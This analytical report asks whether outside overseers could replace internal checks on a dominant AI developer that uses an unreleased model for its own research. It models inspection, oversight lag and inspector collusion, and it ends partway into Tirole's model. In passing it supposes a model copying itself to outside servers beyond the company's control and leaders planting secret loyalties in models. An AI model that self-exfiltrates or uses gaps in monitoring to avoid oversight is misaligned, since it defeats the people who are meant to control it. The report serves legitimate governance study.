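# Can Outside Oversight Replace Internal Checks in a Dominant AI Developer?

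## The question and the terms it needs

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People inside those companies check what the leadership does. For example, safety researchers may hold up a launch, security staff may refuse a permission, and directors may ask for a delay. Regulators, courts, inspectors, independent testers and outside boards check the leadership from outside. Insiders and outsiders rely on each other, and outsiders learn much of what they know from insiders.

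The question is whether outsiders alone could keep an AI developer in check. It matters most in the extreme case where one developer is far ahead of all the others and has a single chain of command. If outsiders could check such a company well enough, it would not need rival centres of power inside, and it could keep whatever advantages come from having one boss.

A few terms need fixed meanings. A *dominant AI actor* is a developer so far ahead that no rival can match its systems or easily expose its conduct. *Unified command* means that one person or small group decides for the whole organisation and can overrule everyone in it. Under *internal pluralism*, by contrast, several bodies inside the organisation can each question, delay or block the leadership. Having many departments is not enough for that. A safety team whose objections the chief executive can set aside gives advice, and a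 company full of such teams still has unified command. Dominance is a separate matter from command: a dominant developer could be plural inside, and plenty of small firms with no power over anyone have one boss. (Whether the world would be safer with one leading AI project or several is a different dispute again.)

*External accountability* is an organisation's duty to explain its decisions to outside bodies that can impose consequences. An *overseer* is any outside body that checks the developer, such as a regulator, evaluator, court or board.

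### Why anyone would want a single command

The classic case comes from Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70* (1788), which defends the single president in the proposed American constitution. Hamilton wrote that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" mark the work of one man far more than the work of many, and that they fade as the number grows. The same reasoning applies to an AI company. If the newest model starts copying itself to an outside server, somebody should be able to cut the connection without a vote. And if a thief could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), the fewer people who handle them the better.

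Hamilton's other argument is that a single command gives the public one person to question and blame. When a governor shares decisions with a council, the governor says the council overruled him, the council says the governor proposed it, and the public cannot tell whom to punish. He had seen this happen with appointments to office in New York. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, calls this "the problem of many hands" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He writes that so many people work on a policy that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what.

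Hamilton's argument for unified command poses a problem for anyone who hopes to replace internal checks with external ones. He named two ways to destroy unity. One is to split the office between equals, like Rome's two consuls. The other is to leave one man nominally in charge but require a council's agreement, which he thought had similar though less severe faults. That objection applies whether the council is inside or outside the organization. An outside regulator whose consent the leadership needs will also slow it down and give it an excuse when things go wrong ("they approved it"). So replacing an internal veto with an external one does not recover all of the speed and clarity that made unified command attractive.

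### What internal checks do

People who can object inside a company do at least four jobs, and a substitute has to do them too.

The first is catching errors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), written by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues for the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that developers may learn what an internal system can do mostly by using it, and so may discover its flaws only after something fails. In that case, the staff who work with the system every day are best placed to notice a flaw, but this helps only if the leadership cannot dismiss what they find.

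Internal checks also stop leaders from misusing the company. In such cases, the leaders understand the facts but want the wrong thing, up to and including using AI to seize power. Better evidence will not change their minds, so somebody has to be able to refuse. One example of misuse is installing secret loyalties in AI models. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that this would probably be easier if a single project developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, because fewer independent people would have the skill to expose the loyalties.

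Another job of oversight is to bring in other values. A developer's leaders can be competent and honest and still judge some questions differently from most people, such as how much risk to accept for faster medical research or whose politics a model should treat as normal. Forethought counts this among the drawbacks of concentrated power, since fewer people get a say in which kinds of future are explored. Test results do not settle such questions, so an overseer staffed entirely by engineers, however good, would not do this job.

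Finally, internal checks make promises credible. Under unified command, whoever makes a promise can also cancel it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. It had issued five versions by February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further change, to the threshold for automated AI research. Revising such a policy may be sensible when the technology moves this fast, but outsiders can rely much more on a promise if someone other than its author must agree to any change. Forethought make the same point about a single project, where checks and balances would be easier to go back on because they would be a matter of policy, whereas competition is a matter of survival.

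Bovens found three recurring purposes in writing on public accountability, which match three of these jobs fairly well. Learning corresponds to catching errors, preventing abuse of power corresponds to stopping misuse, and popular control corresponds to bringing in other values. Credible promises have no obvious counterpart in his list, perhaps because the public bodies he had in mind act under laws they cannot rewrite alone. A private company's safety policy does not have that legal backing by default.

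Even so, internal checks may not work well today. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies. Researchers and employees, whom Mills does not name, told her they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their accounts do not show that executives did so, but they do suggest that many of those who object can raise concerns without being able to block a decision.

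### What an overseer needs

Bovens considers an organisation accountable when it owes a particular body an explanation of its conduct, when that body can ask further questions and reach a verdict, and when the verdict can have consequences. Publishing documents does not by itself make an organisation accountable, because no one in particular has to read them or can demand an answer. The verdict does not have to lead to punishment, as long as it could. Together, this definition and the four jobs give five conditions that an overseer has to meet.

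It needs information. The *information gap* is the difference between what the developer knows about its systems and conduct and what the overseer knows.

Outside oversight needs to be fast. The *oversight lag* is the time between a risky decision and the moment an overseer can act on it. Bovens treats accountability as mostly retrospective, though he adds that people also behave differently when they expect to be questioned. After-the-fact judgement suits reversible decisions but works badly for irreversible ones.

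Outside oversight needs competence, because overseers can have access to the evidence and still not know what it means. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, saw a large amount of confidential data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

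Outside oversight needs to be independent, both at the start and years later. *Capture* means that an overseer has come to serve the interests of the body it oversees.

An outside overseer also needs the power to impose consequences, either directly or through another body. Ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce anything, as Bovens observes, but they report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. An overseer that relies on another body's power can impose consequences only while that body is willing to act.

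Strength on one condition does not make up for failure on another. An overseer that knows everything and can do nothing is an audience.

Talk of "oversight" also tends to blur three powers. An overseer may have the power to learn, which means it can enter, ask, read and test. It may be able to block, which means it can stop or delay the leadership's decisions. Or it may be able to direct, which means it can tell the company what to do instead. METR's work at Anthropic falls under learning. Anthropic itself asked governments to take the power to block in June 2026, when it called for official authority to stop risky models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The power to direct would do the most against a bad leadership, but it risks a *relocation of power*, in which the overseer ends up controlling the developer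 and control is as concentrated as before.

### A model that stays inside

This report uses one example throughout. The leaders of a dominant AI actor have a new model that is stronger than anything on the market. They decide not to release it and instead have it do much of the company's research. The model proposes ideas, writes the code to test them, runs the experiments, and adds what works to the system that will train the next model.

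This is a case of *internal deployment*, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Stix and colleagues give two reasons why a company might prefer it. AI researchers are the scarcest and costliest labour a developer buys, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company than any customer would pay for it. Keeping the model internal also prevents rivals from studying it. Stix and colleagues expect safeguards to be weaker inside the company, partly because safeguards often reduce what a model can do and partly because there are no customers to complain. A research model may also need permissions that no public product has, such as access to large amounts of computing power or the right to change the company's own code. They acknowledged that the public evidence was thin, and wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment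 "appears absent".

That is no longer quite right, and the example is no longer hypothetical. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it had no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its researchers were using the model heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The contents of Anthropic's report list a review before internal deployment, reviews of code changes, and classifiers that block some actions. Internal use has mattered more since 30 November, when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve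 safety* (2026). The company can still use the models it has during the pause. A few days before the announcement, an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Several groups inside the company could object to the leadership's decision: the safety researchers who tested the model, the security staff who grant its permissions, the engineers who review its code, and the directors. Stix and colleagues would add a standing board to oversee internal deployment, with a technical team to monitor it. Under internal pluralism, at least one of these groups can block the decision, whereas under unified command the leadership can put the model to work even if all of them object.

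To replace internal checks, an outside overseer would first have to know that the model exists and that the company is using it, which it would not learn from a product launch. It would then need to know what the model can do, what permissions it has, how much of its work people read, how much faster research now moves, and what objections staff raised. It would also need the power to attach conditions, withdraw permissions, or stop the work.

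The overseer's deadline for refusing comes early. Before the model starts work, a refusal delays the company. Once the model has written part of the code that trains its successor, a refusal means the company has to discard that work or trust it. When the successor takes over the research, the overseer is assessing a model that the company has already replaced.

Anthropic's case gives a rough idea of the lag. Its August report covered the period to 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE, the company said progress was not yet twice as fast as before AI sped up the work, the level at which it thinks self-improving AI may start to become an issue, though it was less confident of this than it had been. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought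 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

The two dates are sixteen weeks apart. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven of those weeks on a wider assessment, with about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on unreleased models, but without unrestricted access to the models themselves. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the research moves. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. If that held throughout, the sixteen weeks contained thirty-two weeks of progress at the old rate. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times gives about eighteen to forty-six weeks.

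Another question is who declares that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy sets one at the point where the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from her METR colleagues' public findings that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said the same on 10 November in an amended securities filing, based on what it expected from future models. Until then, an outsider who disagreed with the company could publish the disagreement and wait for the company to declare the threshold crossed.

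### No developer is dominant today

No one, including Anthropic, was a dominant AI actor at the end of 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. Even counting unreleased models, no single company is alone in the lead, since according to Mills both Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

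This limits all the evidence from AI companies, because close rivals are themselves a check. Forethought point out that rivals have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a motive to expose it. Competition can also push companies to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety work to look more responsible. A researcher who quits in protest can join a competitor that understands the complaint. A dominant actor would face little or none of this.

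Rivalry hurts oversight in one respect. METR reports that Anthropic removed from the published assessment a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A company with no close rivals would have less reason to do this, though it might still keep secrets to protect its lead, and outsiders would be poorly placed to object. On balance, today's record probably makes outside oversight look more effective than it is, because some of the results that seem to come from oversight may be due to competition.

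## Arguments that a single command can answer to outsiders

### One person to watch

Nobody has yet had to oversee a dominant AI actor, so the arguments for relying on outsiders come mostly from writing about the American presidency. Hamilton thought that one leader was easier to control than several, because the public watches a lone man more closely and suspects him sooner, and he cannot draw on the combined influence of colleagues. Hamilton particularly distrusted small councils. He argued that an artful leader can bring six or twelve people into a common scheme, so a group protects liberty only if it is too large to be united in this way. His example was Rome's decemvirs, a board of ten magistrates who he thought were more dangerous together than any one of them would have been alone. Company boards tend to be about the size he warned against, so his argument is a fair objection to the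 idea that a few co-equal chiefs would make an AI company safe.

Hamilton expected public opinion to restrain a leader, and he expected the public to discover a leader's misconduct and remove or punish him. Unified command helps when people know that something has gone wrong but are unsure whom to blame, as with the New York appointments. It does not help people who are unaware that anyone made a decision. When a dominant developer puts an unreleased model to work on its own research, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about until long afterwards, when knowing whom to blame is less useful. A leader who can keep secrets from enemies, as Hamilton wanted, can also keep them from overseers.

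Hamilton allowed one exception to his case for a single executive. The king of Great Britain reigned for life and nobody could hold him to account, so Hamilton thought it wise to give him a council that answered to the nation for its advice. Otherwise nobody in the executive would have been responsible for anything. In a republic, where the leader is already responsible, a council would only help him avoid blame. The argument for a single command therefore depends on outsiders being able to remove the person in charge. A founder who controls the votes on the company's board is closer to the king than to the president, so Hamilton's reasoning favours a council in that case. Such a council would be weak by the standards of internal pluralism, since the king was free to ignore his council's advice.

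### Politics and promises in place of law

Hamilton assumed that the other branches of government would do their part. In *The Executive Unbound*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2011) doubt that they can. They argue that a strong presidency is inevitable in the modern world, and they describe legislators and courts as "continually behind the pace of events" (quoted in Huq, 2012, *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*), which is the same problem as the oversight lag.

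Posner and Vermeule think public opinion restrains the president, though Posner writes in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed* that many people took their book to mean that the president has unlimited power and that this is a good thing. Vermeule (2011), in *The Constitution in 2020*, borrows a comparison from the historian Macaulay. The Caesars and the Tudor monarchs both faced feeble legal checks, but the Caesars had a great standing army, while the Tudors knew that the nation would rise against them and win if they tried its patience too far. Vermeule's modern president has some of the Caesars' power but lives in fear of opinion polls. He also faces a large class of educated, comfortable people with the time to watch him and the money to support civil liberties groups.

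If that is right, a developer with no effective internal checks might still behave well because it feared a public backlash. But the comparison is less reassuring for AI. The Tudors' subjects felt oppression directly, while a training run has no such direct effect on people outside the company. The Tudors also needed their subjects' cooperation. A company whose models do most of its research depends on fewer people, so it is more like the Caesars. Vermeule cites a finding by Adam Przeworski and his collaborators that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000 a head, in 1995 dollars, had slid into authoritarianism. That is reassuring about countries where voters can remove the government, but it has little bearing on a company.

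Besides fearing a backlash, leaders can choose to constrain themselves. Outsiders have trouble telling good leaders from bad ones because a bad leader can say everything that a good one would. Posner and Vermeule (2007), in *The Credible Executive*, therefore look for actions that would hurt a bad leader more than a good one. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for instance, George W. Bush could have appointed an independent commission to examine the evidence for weapons of mass destruction, and promised not to invade unless it found substantial evidence. He would have kept the legal power to invade anyway, but breaking the promise would have badly damaged him politically. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt brought two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, into his cabinet. They saw the inside information, and could have exposed him if the war strategy had strayed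 too far from what they thought was the public interest.

The head of an AI company could similarly promise that no new model will work on the company's research until an outside commission approves it, or give a well-known critic a senior post with full access. In either case, the leader would give up some control in the hope of gaining more trust later.

How much outsiders can learn from such a promise depends on how likely they are to notice a breach. In a simple model, suppose the promise earns the leader trust worth *B*, and the leader loses *L* if outsiders discover a breach, which they do with probability *p*. A bad leader who intends to break the promise will still make it whenever *B* is greater than *pL*. If *L* is ten times *B*, the promise deters bad leaders only when outsiders have better than a one-in-ten chance of catching them. Below that, good and bad leaders make the same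 promise, and outsiders learn nothing from it. If dominance leaves a leader needing little from the public, the leader also gains little from its trust and may not bother to promise anything.

Posner and Vermeule accept a limit of this kind. Their devices work "so long as voters have some information", and work better the more voters understand. They think most voters in advanced democracies know enough to read such signals, though not enough to judge the policies directly. But they are pessimistic about official overseers on national security, probably the closest comparison to a secretive AI developer. Congress had about 30,000 staff to watch an executive branch with 2.6 million civilian employees, and expertise did not help when it lacked the raw information. Judges, mostly generalists, knew even less. Presidents at least expect to be found out eventually, because American law unseals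 even classified presidential papers after twelve years (with some exceptions), but no similar rule opens a private company's files.

Supporters' best reply to the problem of secrecy is that outsiders can learn something from a leader's refusal to let them in. Once everyone knows that a leader could invite outsiders in, refusing to do so looks worse. Bad leaders can claim that openness is too burdensome, though a dominant developer could not easily blame its competitors. So outsiders who see almost nothing can still draw a conclusion from the refusal, even though they cannot stop what the developer is doing in secret.

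This line of argument is about how well-motivated leaders can get people to believe them. Posner and Vermeule set aside the question of what to do about a leader everyone knows to be bad. One purpose of internal checks is to prevent misuse, and Posner and Vermeule's devices do little for that purpose beyond helping to identify the culprit.

Huq doubts that politics can restrain anyone without help from law. His main example is the financial crisis of September 2008, when the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, went down on one knee to beg the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, for legislation. The subject was highly technical, the executive knew far more about it than Congress did, and the need was urgent. If the executive could ever act without Congress, it should have been able to then. Huq also points to the budget riders Congress used to stop Barack Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo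 Bay. He concludes that law and politics complement each other and that neither can replace the other.

The episode is also mildly encouraging for outside oversight, because Congress had power over Paulson by controlling something he needed, whether or not its members understood credit derivatives. Overseers of an AI developer might get similar power by controlling permits for data centres, for example, though they would still need to know when to use it.

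### Why Madison wanted checks inside as well

The best-known argument for internal checks is James Madison's in *The Federalist 51*. He calls dependence on the people the "primary controul" on a government, but adds that experience has taught the need for "auxiliary precautions", by which he meant dividing the government so that its parts could resist each other. Each part needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and should not depend on them for their pay. They also need the legal means to resist and a personal motive for doing so. As Madison put it, "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He saw the same policy at work in private as well as public affairs, so it is not much of a stretch to apply it to a company. A safety team whose members owe their jobs and pay to the chief executive would fail to meet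 nearly all of these requirements.

A good answer in defense of outside oversight is that the constitution Madison was defending left the presidency in the hands of one person. Congress and the courts are inside the government but outside the presidency. If the AI company corresponds to the presidency, and regulators and courts to the other branches, then Madison and Hamilton agree that one boss is acceptable as long as strong outsiders check him. The analogy fails on information, however. Congress knows the president has an army because it votes the money for it, but an AI regulator may have to find out for itself that a model exists.

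Neal Katyal, another law professor, went further in 2006 and argued for a separation of powers within the executive branch, because he thought Congress had largely given up checking the president. In Posner and Vermeule's account of his proposals, agencies would overlap and compete, civil servants would have stronger job protection, and insulated officials, much like judges, would settle disputes inside the executive. They consider the plan self-defeating because a president who wants as much power as possible will not set up checks on himself, and a Congress too passive to oversee him will not force him to.

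That is a strong objection, but it also applies to outside oversight. A government too passive to require checks inside an AI company is unlikely to run a demanding regulator. The objection also assumes that the leader is already powerful when someone proposes the checks. A developer that still needs investors, scarce staff and government goodwill might accept limits that it would refuse once it was dominant, though those limits might not last after that.

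Gillian Metzger argues in *The Interdependent Relationship Between Internal and External Separation of Powers* (2009) that internal and external checks depend on each other. Roosevelt's cabinet illustrates this well, although the example comes from the other side of the debate. Stimson and Knox could reassure the public only because they sat inside the administration and did not owe their careers to the president's party, so this apparent substitute for internal checks included independent insiders.

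Some insiders can veto a decision, and an outside regulator with the legal power to block it could in principle do that instead. Other insiders act as witnesses who tell outsiders that there is something to block, and it is hard to see who would replace them when a model is used only inside the company. (A later section gives statistics on how often insiders expose wrongdoing.) So a company might be able to do without rival centres of power and have one boss whose decisions only outsiders can stop, but it would still need people inside whom the boss could not silence.

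### Who oversees the overseer

An overseer strong enough to stop a dominant developer might misuse that power. Posner and Vermeule raise this problem about Congress, whose members may have bad motives of their own and may obstruct a good president, so that the remedy "could be worse than the disease". Judges have a similar difficulty, because they need officials to carry out their orders and the public to punish officials who do not. The public will do this only if it trusts the judges. Appointing someone to oversee the overseer raises the same question about the new appointee, and so on without end.

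Democracies usually make voters the final overseers. This works badly under secrecy, because voters cannot tell an honest regulator from a captured one if both report that everything is in order.

Another option is to have the overseers check each other. Publius pointed out that the states and the federal government would control each other while each also controlled itself. For an AI developer, this might mean two agencies that answer to different authorities. Both would need to see the raw evidence, since an agency that sees only the other's summary can check very little. The arrangement also fails if the agencies collude with each other or with the company. The next section discusses formal models of this possibility.

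In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz answered, roughly, that the series of guardians can stop at people who enforce the rules because they think it right, even when nobody is watching them. This does not require everyone to be honest, but the honest people must be able to see what is going on. In a secretive company, the people who can see this are mostly its own staff and any evaluators who work beside them, and under unified command the boss can decide which of them stay.

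### Checks on a single AI project

Forethought apply these worries to a single Western project to build AGI, which they expect would work closely with the American government. They list some limits its designers could impose, such as greater transparency about its capabilities and risk analyses, and restrictions on political lobbying, advertising and investment in media companies. Then they ask what would stop the project from ignoring these limits once it had enormous power. They have not seen a convincing answer, though they allow that one might exist. They also expect a single project to be more closely tied to the government than several projects would be, partly because there is only one president to deal with several projects. A closer relationship makes the government a less independent overseer.

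Even if regulators know everything about the model that is doing the company's research, they may be unable to make the company switch it off. Their order has force only if somebody the company depends on will act on it, such as an electricity supplier, a bank, the police or the company's own engineers.

Internal checks face the same difficulty, since a leader who can defy a court can also dismiss a safety board. Their one advantage is that the leadership may need the people it would have to overrule. For example, a training run cannot start if the engineers refuse to start it. That advantage shrinks as models take over the engineers' work, as happens in the case of the internal research model. The difficulty of enforcement is therefore a reason to put both internal and external checks in place early, but not a reason to prefer internal checks in the long run.

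Some of Forethought's other proposals avoid the problem by preventing dominance. The leading project might have to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Forethought thinks such measures, together with significant outside oversight, could make it very unlikely for the leader to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If they worked, the leader would no longer be a dominant AI actor in the full sense.

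Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, more or less takes dominance as given and designs checks for a project under the US government's direct control. An act of Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts that could approve or forbid training models at a new scale and using them inside the project. Before each major step, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe in a particular setting. If the team could not make the case, the work would stop. Internal use of a new model would require the approval of a supermajority of the board. Board members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff.

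On paper, this deals with much of the research-model example. The board would know about the model, and the oversight lag would largely disappear because permission comes before use. Promises would also be more credible, since the project's leaders could not rewrite an act of Congress by themselves. But such a binding power would be unusual, judging by Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents. The Interim Committee of 1945 could only advise the president on nuclear matters. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has a right to access nuclear weapons facilities and to receive an answer to its recommendations, but the Department of Energy can reject them. The closest match is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members make binding rules for reactors.

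The design includes other checks besides the board. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, but longer halts would need approval from more senior people, and the board would have the final say. An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its own safety rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take it to a panel, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous, and could appeal the result. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version of this process, the three panel members ideally come from outside the objector's chain of command.

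Hastings-Woodhouse wants all this because the technical teams will be the first to know of a danger. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, an American government system for sending critical intelligence to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Even a project under final outside authority would therefore rely on insiders to report dangers and, for the first hour or so, to refuse to go ahead.

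The legal protection for those insiders is uncertain. The US Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether existing whistleblower law covers dissent channels. Contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests changing the law so that a reasonable belief would be enough.

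The proposal has a larger gap on misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for an internal power grab, but she leaves concentrated power in general outside its scope and confines the board to technical safety as far as possible. A model that reliably did whatever the project's leaders asked might pass the board's tests and still give those leaders what they needed to seize power. Another weakness is that she suggests appointing board members much like nuclear safety officials, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The president, who ultimately controls the project, would then be choosing the people who check it, which Madison's rule about appointments was meant to prevent.

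## Models of inspection, delay and collusion

A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would still have to find out whether the project was obeying it, and someone would have to make sure the board reported what it found. Economists and political scientists have modelled both problems, mostly with polluters, factory foremen and government agencies in mind. The models are simple and the sums of money below are made up, but they help show which of an overseer's weaknesses do the most damage.

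### The inspection game

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party is following legal rules. The inspector wants to deter violations. If one happens, the inspector wants the best possible chance of detecting it, and of detecting it soon.

Suppose the law forbids the company whose unreleased model does its research from letting that model change its training code without the overseer's permission. The leaders are thinking of doing so anyway, and the breach is worth *G* to them. The overseer inspects with probability *p*, an inspection uncovers the breach with probability *q*, and the company then loses *F*. The expected loss is *pqF*, so the threat deters the leaders only if *pqF* is greater than *G*. This condition resembles the one for a leader's broken promise, except that the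 chance of discovery has two parts. The overseer's budget and effort determine *p*, while *q* depends largely on the information gap.

Suppose the breach is worth $100 million to the company, the overseer inspects half the time, an inspection succeeds with probability *q* = 60%, and the fine is $400 million. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × $400 million, or $120 million, so the company obeys the law. If the information gap widens and *q* falls to 30%, the expected loss drops to $60 million and the company breaks the law. To deter it again, the overseer would have to inspect more than five-sixths of the time, or the legislature would have to raise the fine above $667 million.

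Dominance makes *G* larger if a breach that secures a commanding lead is worth more than one that helps a company keep up. If *G* rises to $300 million while a statute keeps the fine at $400 million, the expected loss is only $240 million, less than *G*, even with *q* back at 60% and an inspection every time. Since neither probability can exceed one, no amount of inspection can deter a company once *G* is larger than *F*. Tying the fine to revenue would help, but a model that stays inside the company can give its leaders a large advantage long before it brings in any revenue.

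*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example of an auditor inspecting a company that handles personal data. She checks 8 of the company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those she checks. Her chance of catching any particular fault is therefore 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits. It recommends improving detection and choosing the riskiest controls to check, which does more good than hiring extra auditors.

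All this assumes the auditor has a complete list of the twenty controls. If a developer leaves its research model off the list, the auditor can check every item on it and find nothing wrong.

So far *p* has been fixed, but inspections cost money and the overseer can choose how many to make. If the company always obeyed, inspecting would be a waste, and if the overseer never inspected, the company would always cheat. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. The company is indifferent when *pqF* equals *G*, so in the original example the overseer inspects 42% of the time. Suppose an inspection costs the overseer $3 million and catching a breach is worth $25 million to it. The overseer is then indifferent when the company cheats 20% of the time, because 0.2 × 0.6 × $25 million is $3 million.

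The fine does not appear in that last calculation. If the legislature doubles it, the overseer inspects half as often and the company cheats as often as before. Game theorists call this the "paradox of penalties", and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same pattern for an AI system that solves problems while an auditor checks its work. Researchers dispute how well the paradox holds when the game repeats or has more players. A wider information gap, by contrast, raises the rate of cheating. When *q* falls by half, the overseer has to inspect 83% of the time, and the company still cheats twice as often, at 40%.

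The overseer can escape the paradox if it moves first. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses an inspector who announces a strategy and commits to it. If the overseer binds itself to inspect 43% of the time, the company's expected loss from disobeying is just over $103 million, and it does better to obey every time. This commitment is hard to keep after years of finding nothing, when the inspections look easy to cut. A law that fixes the number of inspections would help as long as the developer cannot get it repealed.

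### What a delay costs

When deterrence fails, the damage depends on how long the overseer takes to step in. This oversight lag includes the time spent waiting for an inspection, interpreting the evidence, and deciding on and enforcing a response. If research moves at a steady rate, the progress made before the overseer can act is the lag multiplied by that rate. If research then moves twice as fast, the overseer has to halve its lag to keep that progress the same. METR estimates a speedup of roughly this size at Anthropic.

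| Oversight lag | Progress at the old pace | Progress at twice the pace | Lag needed at twice the pace to stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 1 week |
| Three months | 3 months | 6 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| One year | 1 year | 2 years | 6 months |

The table understates the problem if the pace of research is still rising. Suppose research starts at twice the old pace and speeds up smoothly, doubling again over a year. During a one-year lag, the developer would then make almost 2.9 years of progress at the old pace, compared with two years in the table. A three-month lag would allow about six and a half months of progress, and the figure for a two-week lag would hardly change.

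Weak detection also adds to the lag. In the data-protection example, each audit has a 32% chance of finding a fault, so finding it takes just over three audits on average. With annual audits, a fault that appears at a random moment waits an average of six months for the first audit and about two more years to be found, or about 2.6 years in all. Even if the auditor never missed a fault in a control she checked, the average would be two years. Monthly audits of the original quality would cut the 2.6 years to under three months, at twelve times the cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the length of the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate within it. That may be reasonable for data protection, where finding a fault eventually is still valuable, but the cycle probably matters more for a developer whose models improve every few months.

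According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance is that the time inspectors take to detect a diversion of nuclear material should roughly match the time a state would need to turn that material into parts for a bomb. The guidance assumes that the state has already built the facilities, tested the processes and assembled the non-nuclear components. Inspectors may accept a longer delay in a state where they have concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

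For the research model, the equivalent deadline is the point at which nobody can undo the breach, perhaps when the model's successor takes over the research. If reaching that point would take six months at the old pace and research now moves twice as fast, the overseer has three months. It would still have time to act after a two-week lag but not after a three-month one, and a yearly review could come nine months too late. The six-month figure is the weak part of the analogy, because nobody can estimate timelines for AI research as firmly as engineers can estimate how long it takes to shape plutonium.

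### Penalties that come too late

A fine can deter a company from breaking a rule, but it does not repair the harm if the company breaks the rule anyway. If a breach lets a model copy itself beyond the company's control, fining the company does not recover the copies. This matters because the threat of a fine sometimes fails, and in the example above the company still cheated one time in five.

The overseer may also be unable to punish the developer by the time it finds the breach. Let *s* be the chance that the overseer can still impose the fine. The condition for deterrence becomes *pqsF* greater than *G*, and an *s* of one half weakens deterrence as much as halving *q* did. Dominance probably lowers *s*, since a government that relies on the company's models will hesitate to punish it. In the worst case, the breach itself prevents the overseer from punishing the leaders. They would then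 pay the fine only if their attempt failed, and as *s* approaches zero, the fine needed to deter them grows without limit. But *F* is limited, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and leaders who expect lasting control over a whole industry may have more than that to gain.

Stopping a breach early deters a company more than a fine alone because the company also loses the gain. It then obeys if *pq*(*F* + *G*) is greater than *G*. The dominant developer in the earlier example stood to gain $300 million and faced a $400 million fine, an inspection every time and a 60% chance of discovery. The fine alone cost it $240 million on average, which did not deter it. If discovery also cancels the gain, the average loss is $420 million and the company obeys. This is why it is attractive to require permission before a new model starts work, as Hastings-Woodhouse's board would, though the overseer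 must still be able to catch a company that does not ask.

### When the inspector sides with the company

The inspection game assumes that the inspector is honest. The French economist Jean Tirole dropped that assumption in a model circulated as a working paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), and published in 1986. In the model, an owner hires an agent to do the work and a supervisor to watch the agent. For AI oversight, the owner is the public, the supervisor is the overseer and the agent is the AI developer.

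In Tirole's example, a worker in a workshop makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner cannot tell which when she has to pay him. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the owner can see every payment that anyone makes to anyone else, honest supervision costs her only the engineer's salary. She pays him a fixed wage, so he has no reason to lie, and bases the worker's pay on the engineer's report.

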